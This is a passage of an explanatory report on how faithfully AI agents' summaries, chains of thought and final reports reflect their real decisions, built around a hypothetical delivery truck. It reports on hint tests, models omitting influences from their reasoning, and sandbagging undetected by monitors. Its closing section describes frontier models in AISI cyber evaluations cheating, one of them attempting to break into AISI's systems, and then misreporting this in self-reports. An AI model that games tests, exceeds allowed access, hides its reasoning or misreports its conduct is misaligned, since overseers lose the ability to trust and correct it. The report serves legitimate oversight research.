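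This score measures agreement between two sets of observers, so it wouldn't fall if both missed a rare behavior. Admoni and colleagues also generated ten summaries for each agent and kept the one whose meaning was fifth closest to the average, to balance general and specific statements. But if only one summary mentioned an odd exception, it might well have been too far from the average to be chosen.

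In a study of 192 people, 75.5 percent preferred GPT-4 Turbo's text summaries to HIGHLIGHTS clips. Some said the text explained why the agent acted as it did, but people who read it were not significantly better at identifying which of three videos showed the agent described. The model had only a record of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so any reasons it gave were guesses. GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old, and a current model would probably write a better summary, but it would still have to guess the agent's reasons from the same record.

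In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make written explanations easier to test by turning them back into rules. They used fixed templates to write the explanations because the three language models they tried left out some of the information. Their program converts each feature into a level such as "low" or "high", groups similar states in which the agent took the same action, and drops the least frequent states. It then writes down what the remaining states in each group have in common.

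Suppose the method grouped all 82 of the truck's bridge trips together and kept the most frequent states until they covered 95 percent of the group. It would keep the two kinds of light trip and drop the overweight crossings. The explanation would be "bridge when the load is light, long road when the load is heavy and the camera is on." This is better than the truck's own explanation because it includes the camera. Terra and colleagues also count the recorded states that no rule covers, here 2 percent. An engineer who looked them up would find the two overweight crossings.

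### What average agreement misses

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) observes that research in this field has put little emphasis on analysis that doesn't depend on the user. Fidelity is still the usual objective measure, used in both *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) and *ReShap* (2026).

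User studies don't necessarily test whether a summary matches the policy it describes. The SILVER study gave 30 people a decision tree and asked them to work out what the tree would do, which tests only whether people can read the tree.

Some newer work examines the agent's internal processing. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies policies that write out their reasoning before deciding whether to intervene. It compares the type of intervention stated in the text with the type that can be read from the network's activations. It also cuts the reasoning short, or replaces it with neutral filler, to see whether the decision depends on the text's content. These tests could distinguish between two policies that always choose the same actions, which fidelity can't do.

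Even as a measure of actions, fidelity barely reflects rare errors, as the truck's score of 98 percent showed. The same weakness affects programs that fit short summaries to recorded behavior by maximizing agreement, because omitting the rarest distinctions reduces agreement the least.

The recording may also miss the rare state altogether. If 2 percent of the truck's trips are overweight crossings, there is a 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13 percent chance that 100 recorded trips include none. A 95 percent chance of recording at least one would require 149 trips.

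Testing each distinct state once would lower the truck's explanation from 98 to 75 percent, because the explanation is wrong in one of the four states. Testing every state is possible with four states but not with a billion. VIPER's weighting helps when the agent's reward reflects what the overseer cares about, which the truck's doesn't. An engineer could also report fidelity separately for each kind of situation. Fidelity would be zero for heavy loads with the camera off, but the engineer would have to know to group situations by whether the camera was on.

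## What a language model's written reasoning leaves out

A recording of a learned policy shows only what the agent observed and did. When a language model writes a chain of thought before acting, the recording also includes text produced between observation and action, which the model uses as it continues. The text is therefore part of the computation, unlike an outside observer's summary, but it describes that computation only very coarsely.

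### One token at a time

After its last layer, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls this an information bottleneck because the model has to compress its activations into that one token.

A language model's written reasoning holds far less information than the computation that produced it. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model that Jia and Mu (2026) test in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, has 42 layers with 3,584 numbers at each, or about 150,000 numbers for every token. Its vocabulary has roughly 256,000 entries, so the choice of one token carries at most 18 bits, as much as the answers to 18 yes-or-no questions.

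A language model keeps the activations it computed for earlier tokens and can use them while it works on later ones. But only text can carry information from a late layer back to an early one, as Korbak and colleagues point out. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) uses this limit to define opaque serial depth, the longest run of dependent steps a model can complete between two points where a person could read an intermediate result. Reasoning that fits within that depth doesn't have to appear in the text.

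*State over Tokens* (2025) claims that written reasoning is an important part of the process that leads to a language model's answer, and that people can sometimes read it as a series of logical steps, but that it is not a faithful explanation of the model's computation. These claims are compatible. Someone adding up a restaurant bill may write down subtotals to use later, but the subtotals won't show how they added each pair of numbers or why they left out the wine.

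Suppose a language model steers the delivery truck, and its prompt states the load and whether the bridge camera is on. When the load is heavy and the camera is off, the model writes, "The schedule is tight and the bridge is quicker, so take the bridge." The camera's status can raise the probability of the word "bridge" through the model's activations, even though the model never writes "camera".

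### The hint test

Researchers look for these omissions by planting a factor and checking whether the model mentions it. The usual procedure, called a hint test, has four steps.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint in the prompt that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought in those cases acknowledges the hint.

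For the truck, a tester would present the same heavy load with the camera on and then off. If the route changes and the reasoning doesn't mention the camera, the model fails the test.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method of planting biasing features in a prompt and checking whether the model's explanation mentions them. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), these features included worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern, and the tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. The features changed the models' answers, but the explanations rarely mentioned them.

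In 2025 Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The researchers used six kinds of hint on questions from two standard tests, MMLU (general academic knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science). When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Written reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When the researchers trained a model in settings that rewarded exploiting a hint, it learned to use the hint but mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

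Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models (models anyone can download) from nine developers. Each model answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer. The other five added text, and with those hints, the model switched to the hinted answer in about a third of runs. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning in those 10,276 cases acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer.

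The overall rate was 69.7 percent, far above the earlier results. It ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size and reasoning length each explained very little of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost twice its score in Anthropic's test. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a broader standard for acknowledgment account for the difference. Young ran each version of a question only once, so some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the hint.

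In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same cases differently. A program searched for telltale phrases, and a panel of three language models judged the cases it missed. This method found acknowledgment in 82.6 percent of cases.

| Hint | What the prompt claims | Switched answers | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
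|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this answer before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor favors it | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A data tag lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unethical | Someone got it from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The two methods disagree most about cases involving the professor's opinion. In 883 of these cases the phrase search and panel accepted a chain of reasoning that Claude rejected, and the reverse happened only twice. In most of the 883, the reasoning probably mentioned the professor without giving the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. The choice of method also changes which model looks best, since Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by one method and seventh by the other.

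Which standard to use depends on the reader. If the truck's model writes "the camera is off today" and then says it chose the bridge to stay on schedule, it has mentioned the camera but given a different reason. That is a poor explanation, but an overseer at least knows to ask about the camera. If the reasoning never mentions the camera, it gives the overseer no reason to ask. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young found that models did not acknowledge the factor in either the reasoning or the final answer in 11.8 percent of similar cases.

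Hint tests may also overstate how often models disclose ordinary influences, since the hints usually point to wrong answers. Young cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but under 2 percent of helpful ones.

No comparable figure exists for the strongest current models. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), published in November, no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both report some results but measure faithfulness differently.

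### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Researchers often call a chain of thought unfaithful if it omits a hint that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that this confuses incompleteness with unfaithfulness. A model's computation is spread over many numbers at once, and turning it into a sequence of words has to lose something. A missing hint may therefore only show that the account is incomplete, and what the model did write could still reflect how it reached the answer.

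Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, on three sets of questions. The hints were a professor's opinion, a metadata tag, and black squares marking an answer in both the worked examples and the question. By the usual standard, at least 80 percent of the chains of thought that ended in the hinted answer were unfaithful, including nearly all of those with metadata or black-square hints. Zaman and Srivastava offer three lines of evidence that this standard is too harsh.

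Some of the supposedly unfaithful chains passed other tests of faithfulness. In one test, a chain passes if replacing all of it with three dots changes the model's answer. More than 20 percent of these chains passed in many settings, and 60 percent did in one. In another test, the model is trained to forget a single reasoning step, and the chain passes if this changes the answer the model gives without written reasoning. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half the eligible chains passed.

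These results show that the text affected the answer, or at least contained information the model relied on, but not that it gave the real reason. Suppose the truck's model invents a tight schedule to justify using the bridge, then chooses the bridge partly because it has just read about the schedule. If replacing the text with dots changed the route, the chain would pass the test, even though the camera prompted the model to invent the schedule.

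Zaman and Srivastava then asked whether a model that omits the hint once would mention it on another attempt. They drew 128 samples for each question and used a score called faithful@k, the chance that at least one of k samples mentions the hint. For each question, it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of samples that end in the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. The fraction is the chance that none of the k chosen samples mentions the hint. With 10 samples, 2 of which mention it, and k = 4, the score is

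1 − C(8, 4) / C(10, 4) = 1 − 70/210 ≈ 0.67

For a single sample it is only 0.2.

With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B's score rose to nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black-squares hints, extra samples barely raised any of the three models' scores. Among the larger models, Qwen3 32B improved with all three hints, but most with the professor hint, and Llama 3.3 70B improved mainly with the professor hint.

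Models that mention hints at random could also produce this rise. Zaman and Srivastava read it as a sign of incomplete reporting, arguing that random faithfulness wouldn't make scores climb steadily and would make them climb in a similar way for every hint. But under the formula, a score can never fall as k grows, so a steady climb is guaranteed if any sample mentions the hint. The climb can also differ between hints if the model mentions them at different rates. A hint mentioned at random in 13 percent of samples would score about 0.89 at k = 16, while one mentioned in 0.1 percent would score about 0.02, which would look flat on a graph.

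Even if their reading is right, someone who sees one chain of thought learns nothing from the others the model might have written. An overseer could pay for more samples, but a truck that has already crossed the bridge did so based on a single chain of thought.

The flat scores are also a problem for the paper's argument. According to the paper, extra samples wouldn't help if the model were really unfaithful, and they didn't help the small models with metadata or black squares. A tag that gives away the answer is closer to what an overseer worries about than a professor's opinion is.

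The comparison with compression is also weak, because a model that must leave out most of its activations still has room for the one fact that changed its answer. It can disclose a hint in a four-word sentence such as "The metadata says C." Zaman and Srivastava suggest that tight limits on length explain much of the apparent unfaithfulness, but faithful@k counts more samples without making any of them longer. In Anthropic's test, the chains that omitted the hint were longer than the ones that mentioned it.

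Their third and strongest line of evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of the hint into a direct part and a part that passes through the text. They took the text the model wrote without the hint (the old text) and the text it wrote with the hint (the new text), and measured the probability of the hinted answer under different combinations of hint and text.

Direct effect = p(hint, old text) − p(no hint, old text)

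Indirect effect = p(no hint, new text) − p(no hint, old text)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the old text and no hint. Adding only the hint raises it to 0.30, and swapping in only the new text raises it to 0.45. The hint's direct effect is 0.20 and its indirect effect is 0.35, so more of its influence passes through the text, even if the text never mentions the hint.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, though it was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than the direct effect. The text worked partly by making the other answers less likely. With the metadata hint, the direct effect generally dominated. In Qwen3 32B, the text written under that hint made the hinted answer less likely, so the hint presumably changed the answer in spite of the written reasoning.

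This is good evidence that the text affects the model's answer, but the text could still be a rationalization. Some chains state the answer, and a chain that includes "so the answer is C" will make C more likely however the model arrived at it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) similarly treats reasoning as faithful only if the prompt influences the answer through the text. The truck's invented schedule would also meet that requirement if the camera affected the route only by prompting the invention.

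Zaman and Srivastava are right that a hint missing from the written reasoning doesn't by itself prove that the rest of it is false. To show that, a tester has to change a reason the text gives and find that the answer stays the same. But the reasoning is no safer to rely on if we call it incomplete instead of false.

People who read chains of thought closely also find many omissions. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 chains from four models. The most common signs of unfaithfulness they recorded were skipped steps (24 percent) and selective explanation (20 percent). The experts judged 52 percent of the chains with wrong answers to be unfaithful, compared with 23 percent of those with right answers.

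But the experts could see only the text, so they may have marked down some chains for bad reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), using a measure based on the models' own probabilities, found no consistent link between faithfulness and correctness, but it did find that answers were less faithful to the reasoning when the model was less certain of its answer.

### Do the written steps matter?

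Researchers use the hint test to find causes missing from the written reasoning. They can also test whether the model's answer depends on the steps it did write. If it doesn't, those steps don't explain how the model reached the answer.

Jia and Mu took questions that a model had answered correctly and corrupted one step of its reasoning, for example by changing a 2 to a 7. They deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. They counted the error as having spread if the model's final answer was wrong. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives the share of continuations in which the error spread, with the model's ordinary accuracy in brackets.

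| Questions | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
| MMLU | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, errors spread more on the sets that were harder for them. The three sets differ in other ways, so Jia and Mu also compared more similar questions. When they corrupted numbers in Gemma's reasoning, the error spread in 3.9 percent of cases on GSM8K and 64.5 percent on harder arithmetic. Within MMLU, where every question has the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5 percent for high-school psychology to 53.7 percent for the global facts subject.

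Human checkers found that the automatic scoring had overcounted errors on BIG-Bench Hard. In a random sample, they put the error rate at 24 percent instead of 44, which was still higher than the 15 percent they found for MMLU and the zero percent for GSM8K. The pattern fits Korbak and colleagues' argument that a model needs to write out its reasoning only when that reasoning is too long to fit in its activations.

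A model can have a low rate and still use its written reasoning, because it may read an error and correct it, for example by writing "wait, that should be a 2." Jia and Mu tried to separate such corrections from cases in which the model ignored the error, but the split depended heavily on how they worded the instructions for the language model that did the scoring. The difficulty of telling the two apart matters most for the DeepSeek model, which seems to have learned to check its work through training on long reasoning.

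In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 models by removing one sentence from each model's own reasoning and asking for the answer again. Their measure, necessity, is the share of sentences whose removal changed the answer. When two OpenAI models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, necessity was 88 percent for o4-mini and 0.1 percent for GPT-5.4. On GSM8K math problems, the figures were 88 and 9 percent. The paper also describes a middle category, scaffolding, in which writing out the reasoning improves accuracy although no particular sentence matters. Its main example is Kimi K2.5, whose accuracy on GSM8K was 94 percentage points higher with written reasoning, but whose necessity was only 1 percent.

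The scaffolding result is doubtful. Without written reasoning, Kimi labeled only 3 percent of the film reviews correctly, though random guessing would get about half right. Basu and Chakraborty tried several question formats and concluded that the model can't answer without reasoning. But a score so far below chance suggests that the software couldn't read many of the replies.

 

Another possible explanation for low necessity is that the reasoning repeats itself. If a chain contains two routes to the answer and either is enough, removing any one sentence leaves the other route intact, so necessity is zero. Basu and Chakraborty are therefore mistaken when they argue that necessity can be as high as 1/k for a chain with k independent routes, and that GPT-5.4's 0.1 percent would require an absurd 1,000 routes. The model also receives the original question again, along with any later sentence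 that states the conclusion. Deleting the third of eleven steps in a medical diagnosis shouldn't be expected to change the answer if the eleventh step, which names the disease, remains.

High necessity is more informative. Basu and Chakraborty attribute it to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, but their results fit this explanation only loosely. Nemotron Ultra, which they class as lacking such training, had a necessity of 89 percent on GSM8K, and a group of small models averaged 55 percent. Nemotron answered only 43 percent of those problems correctly, so difficulty may better explain its high necessity. They also put Grok 4's reasoning mode in the group without such training because of how it behaved, although its developer hasn't said how it was trained.

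Another of their experiments supports the idea that difficulty matters. They tested three models that seldom depended on any one sentence, using reviews written to contain conflicting signals, such as terrible acting in a beautiful story. Necessity was 28 to 35 percent on these reviews, compared with 3 to 18 percent on reviews with a single clear signal.

The two studies seem to disagree about DeepSeek's reasoning models. Basu and Chakraborty removed a sentence from the reasoning and asked for an answer straight away, and the answer on GSM8K changed more than 90 percent of the time. Jia and Mu corrupted a sentence and let the model keep writing, which rarely led to a wrong answer. The models also differed in size. A model that relies on its written reasoning but checks it would produce both results, since it can correct a wrong step if it is allowed to keep writing.

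### Answers that form before the text

Experimenters can also look inside the model for the moment when its answer becomes readable. They use a probe, a small program trained to predict something from the model's activations, in this case its final answer.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through its chain of thought: using a probe, cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer at once, and asking another language model whether the text so far had reached an answer. The models tested were DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

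On MMLU, the probe could often predict the answer from the start, long before the text indicated one. On the harder GPQA questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap between how quickly the probe and the text-reading model gained accuracy, where zero means the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. Smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 had a smaller gap on MMLU, presumably because the questions were harder for them.

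In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. From the first step, the probe predicted the model's answer with more than 90 percent confidence. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative.

Some of this text may be real checking, since a model that is 90 percent confident can still be wrong, and a check that confirms the answer won't change the probe's prediction. But most of the text on these questions did little to improve accuracy. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95 percent cut the number of tokens by 68 percent and kept 97 percent of the performance.

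Signs of hesitation were more reliable. Backtracking, sudden realizations and second thoughts were less than half as common per step in responses where the probe was confident throughout. On a question about Python, the model first favored one answer, then switched after noting a difference between two versions of the language. The probe's prediction changed at about the same point. Across all the responses, however, the researchers found no consistent order between changes in the activations and changes in the text.

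*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied models' decisions about whether to call a tool, such as a search engine. A probe could predict the decision with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, the researchers also changed the model's activations. Pushing them toward the opposite decision changed what the model did in 7 to 79 percent of examples, depending on the model and the test. When the decision changed, the written reasoning often justified the new one.

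Other models do decide as they write. In *Why2Speak*, a probe predicting whether a reasoning policy would intervene scored 0.664 before the reasoning began, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A program that used only the text of the prompt scored almost as well, at 0.631. The decision became readable only near the end of the reasoning. For a model trained to make the same decision without written reasoning, the probe scored 0.997 at the start.

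Choosing a route for the truck is more like the easy questions than the hard ones, so a probe might well detect "bridge" in the activations before the model writes a word. But this would show only that the model had chosen the bridge. To learn that the camera led to that choice, the overseer would need a probe for the camera and a test of whether changing the part of the activations it identifies changes the route.

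### Is the real reasoning hidden?

In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) argues that researchers should treat a model's hidden activations, rather than its written text, as the main place where reasoning happens. Wang compares this view with two rivals: that the written steps are the reasoning, and that writing them helps mostly by giving the model more computation, regardless of their content.

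Both rival views have some support. Written steps clearly matter when a system forces the answer to depend on them, for example by having the model write a program that other software runs. On some tasks, meaningless filler tokens preserve much of the benefit of written reasoning, which supports the extra-computation view. Wang thinks neither view explains why probes can find answers before the text states them, or why changing a few internal features can improve a model's reasoning without any written steps. Some experimental models reason by feeding activations back into themselves instead of writing tokens, and they do better than ordinary written reasoning on tasks that need backtracking.

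A model uses activations both to write its text and to read it back, so changing the activations can always alter the result, even when the model needs the text to reach it. Strong effects from such changes therefore can't show that the text is secondary, which weakens part of this argument. Wang also acknowledges that many of the experiments changed the amount of computation along with the activations.

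Wang gives three conditions that would support the view that a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. Changing a relevant written step should change the answer while the amount of computation stays the same, extra computation without the meaningful words should not have the same effect, and the model's commitment to an answer should follow the text. Jia and Mu come close to meeting the first condition by corrupting numbers in the text, which hardly changes its length. On hard arithmetic, this led Gemma to a wrong answer 64.5 percent of the time. On GPQA, DeepSeek-R1's answers became readable from its activations at about the same rate as from its text, which is some support for the third condition. Nobody in these studies tested all three conditions on the same task.

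Wang reasonably presents the hidden-reasoning view as a default that could turn out to be wrong for particular tasks. The view fits easy questions, which the model can answer without its written reasoning, much better than it fits long calculations.

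## From full reasoning to summary to final report

Even when a chain of thought includes everything that mattered, the person relying on the agent may never read it. The leading commercial systems shorten the account several more times before it reaches the user. Suppose a language model steers the delivery truck, and one day it takes a heavy load over the bridge while the camera is off.

| Level | What it is for | Who usually sees it | The bridge trip |
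|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Computing the next token | The developer, or anyone running an open-weight model | A very long list of numbers |
| Chain of thought | Working memory | The same people, and some outside evaluators | "Over the limit. The camera is off, so no fine. The schedule is tight. Take the bridge." |
| Provider's summary | Giving customers some view of the reasoning | Customers who turn it on | "Weighed the load against the schedule and chose the bridge." |
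| Answer | Giving the decision | The user | "Taking the bridge, the quickest route today." |
| Final report | Describing how the whole job went | The user, and often the overseer | "All 12 deliveries arrived on time." |

Every statement in the last column is true. But the summary leaves out the camera and the answer also leaves out the load, so someone who reads only the final report has no reason to ask about a bridge.

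A summary based only on the chain of thought can't restore what the chain of thought omitted. The answer could include the missing information, because the model still has access to the prompt and its own activations while writing it, but in practice the answer rarely does.

### What customers see

Anthropic and OpenAI both withhold the raw chain of thought from customers. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer guide for its Claude models, no setting returns it, but customers can request a summary written by a different model. Newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, return no reasoning text unless customers ask for it. Customers receive an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which they send back so that the model can continue from it. They can also see how much reasoning they paid for. In an example from Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, 312 of the 348 tokens a model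 produced were reasoning.

The model that did the reasoning never receives the summary, which is therefore only commentary on the decision.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement. According to its current guide to reasoning models, customers can't see the raw reasoning and must opt in to get a summary. For the latest models, they may first have to verify their organization.

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, gives the company's reasons for not showing users the raw chain of thought. OpenAI wanted to be able to monitor the chain of thought, for example for signs that a model was manipulating a user. Monitoring works only if the model can write freely, so OpenAI decided not to train the reasoning to follow its policies or please users. It didn't want to show users the unpolished text that could result. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage.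 Its current guide mentions safeguards against distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's output. Anthropic says it provides summaries to prevent misuse.

The monitoring argument for hiding raw reasoning is reasonable, because a company that displayed the reasoning would have a strong incentive to make it presentable, which might make it less informative. But the benefit goes to the company's own monitors, while a customer who oversees an agent built on the model has to rely on the summary. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the reasoning has disadvantages and said it tried to make up for them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas in its answer. The answer may still omit ideas that are useful to an overseer, since these can be of no use to the user.

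Customers have sometimes been able to ask for a model's full reasoning. *Extended thinking*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, told those who wanted it for Claude 4 models to contact their account team.

In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found that hidden reasoning was more detailed than the summary shown in its place. The extra detail may not be important, since chains of thought can be repetitive. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but which ideas are key depends on the reader. A better test would be to plant a hint, as in the hint tests, and compare how often the chain of thought and its summary mention it.

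Some researchers don't consider these summaries worth grading. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and assessed only the final answers. The summaries were often empty, and the researchers thought the rest might not be faithful to the hidden reasoning.

Several recent Claude models also write short progress updates between actions for the person watching the agent. Customers who choose to see these updates receive a summary of each one, usually a sentence or two long. According to Anthropic's guide, the models write fewer updates in long chains of actions and when set to work harder, so a long job tends to come with fewer updates even though there is more to report.

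### From the reasoning to the answer

With open-weight models, researchers can read both the chain of thought and the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young examined 10,506 cases in which one of 12 such models had given the wrong answer suggested by a planted hint. Young searched the chain of thought and the answer separately for words that would acknowledge the hint, such as "professor" or "stolen".

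| Chain of thought | Answer | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the hint | Mentions it | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Mentions the hint | Leaves it out | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Leaves it out | Mentions it | 48 | 0.5% |
| Leaves it out | Leaves it out | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The answer mentioned the hint in only 37 percent of cases where the chain of thought did, and in under 4 percent of cases where the chain of thought did not. Someone who reads only the answers will therefore miss most of what the reasoning disclosed.

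The share of cases in which only the reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 19.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 percent for Step-3.5-Flash. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers mentioned it. Models mentioned the hint only in their reasoning more often when they followed a stolen answer key (62.7 percent of cases) than when they followed a professor's opinion (38.7 percent).

These figures probably overstate how selective the models were. Young read more than 60 cases closely and found that in the most common kind of omission, the answer was a single letter, which leaves out the good reasons along with the bad ones. Some of the search terms, such as "source" and "pattern", also have innocent uses, which are more likely to turn up in thousands of words of reasoning than in a short answer.

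The longer answers show all three faults that an explanation of the truck's route can have. Step-3.5-Flash's answer to an anatomy question shows omission. The model worked out that A was correct, noted that the answer key gave C, and answered "C". Its answer to a question about diabetes and catheters shows merging, because it credited "the provided answer key", a phrase that covers both a legitimate key and the stolen one described in the prompt. On the same catheter question, DeepSeek-R1 gave a reason that was false, or at least made up afterward. Its reasoning supported option B, but its answer gave a detailed medical argument for D, based on diluted urine, that appeared nowhere in the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 had one of the lowest rates of omission, so a low rate doesn't guarantee that the reasons in the answer are the real ones.

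Young also found that GPT-OSS-120B wrote in its reasoning that it would not say option D was false, "to avoid confusion". Young calls this direct evidence that the model planned what to suppress. The model did plan the omission, but its stated purpose was clarity. Young hypothesizes that most of the divergence comes from training that rewards only correct answers, which gives a model no incentive to repeat its reasons.

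If the reasoning is hidden, an overseer could ask the model to reason in its visible output instead. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output*, an ICML 2026 paper, tested this substitute on six models. The two kinds of reasoning differed in features such as how much the model talked to itself, checked its work or backtracked. For some models, one or two of these features were enough to tell the two apart more than 90 percent of the time. The difference was larger on harder questions and when the reasoning changed the answer.

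The researchers also tested sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a task. When Claude Sonnet 4 knew it was being monitored, it sandbagged undetected 47 percent of the time when reasoning in its output and 8 percent when reasoning in its hidden thinking. Sandbagging was harder to detect from the visible reasoning because that reasoning left out explicit statements of intent. Sonnet 4 is several generations old, so the exact figures may not carry over to current models, but the result is a good reason not to treat "show your working" as a replacement for the chain of thought. According to Anthropic, some newer Claude models may refuse such a request.

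Losing the chain of thought also makes monitoring worse in general. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that in almost every setting the company studied, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final outputs.

### Cheating in AISI's cyber evaluations

An agent's final report covers what it did as well as why. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compared models' accounts of their conduct with records of their actions. The models had to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system, by hacking within set rules. AISI defined cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that was outside the task's scope or against its rules. It didn't prompt any model to cheat.

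A language model read the full record of each run, including the reasoning, and marked any cheating in the run as a whole and in individual actions. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. Because the monitor can still miss cases, AISI treats the measured cheating rates as minimums.

All five models attempted to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6, GPT-5.5 in 11.4, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. The rates didn't consistently rise or fall with model capability.

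In one case, AISI had mistakenly set up a task with no solution. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

AISI then asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or forbidden. The models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. A user who relied on these self-reports would often have wrongly believed that a run involved no cheating.

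The chain of thought often didn't reveal the cheating either. The Decoder reports that in 87 percent of Opus 4.7's cheating cases, the model wrote no reasoning alongside the action. Opus 4.7 decides at each step whether to write any reasoning, and according to Anthropic's documentation, it can skip reasoning on steps that only process a tool's results. In 40 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this comparison because it didn't have full access to their reasoning, so providers can limit what even a government evaluator is able to check.

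The true share of cheating without relevant reasoning could be higher. AISI's monitor used the reasoning as evidence, so it was probably more likely to miss cheating that the reasoning didn't mention. But some of the actions the monitor flagged may have been legitimate, in which case a model that denied cheating was right.

AISI's term "cheating" does not necessarily imply intent to deceive. Models that acknowledged a forbidden action often described it as allowed, which AISI notes could reflect a genuine misunderstanding. Misunderstanding and concealment can produce identical reports, but clearer rules would fix only the misunderstanding. If the truck's model reported, "I crossed the bridge, as permitted", it might have read the weight limit as applying only to buses, or it might have recognized that the limit applied, crossed anyway and misreported it.

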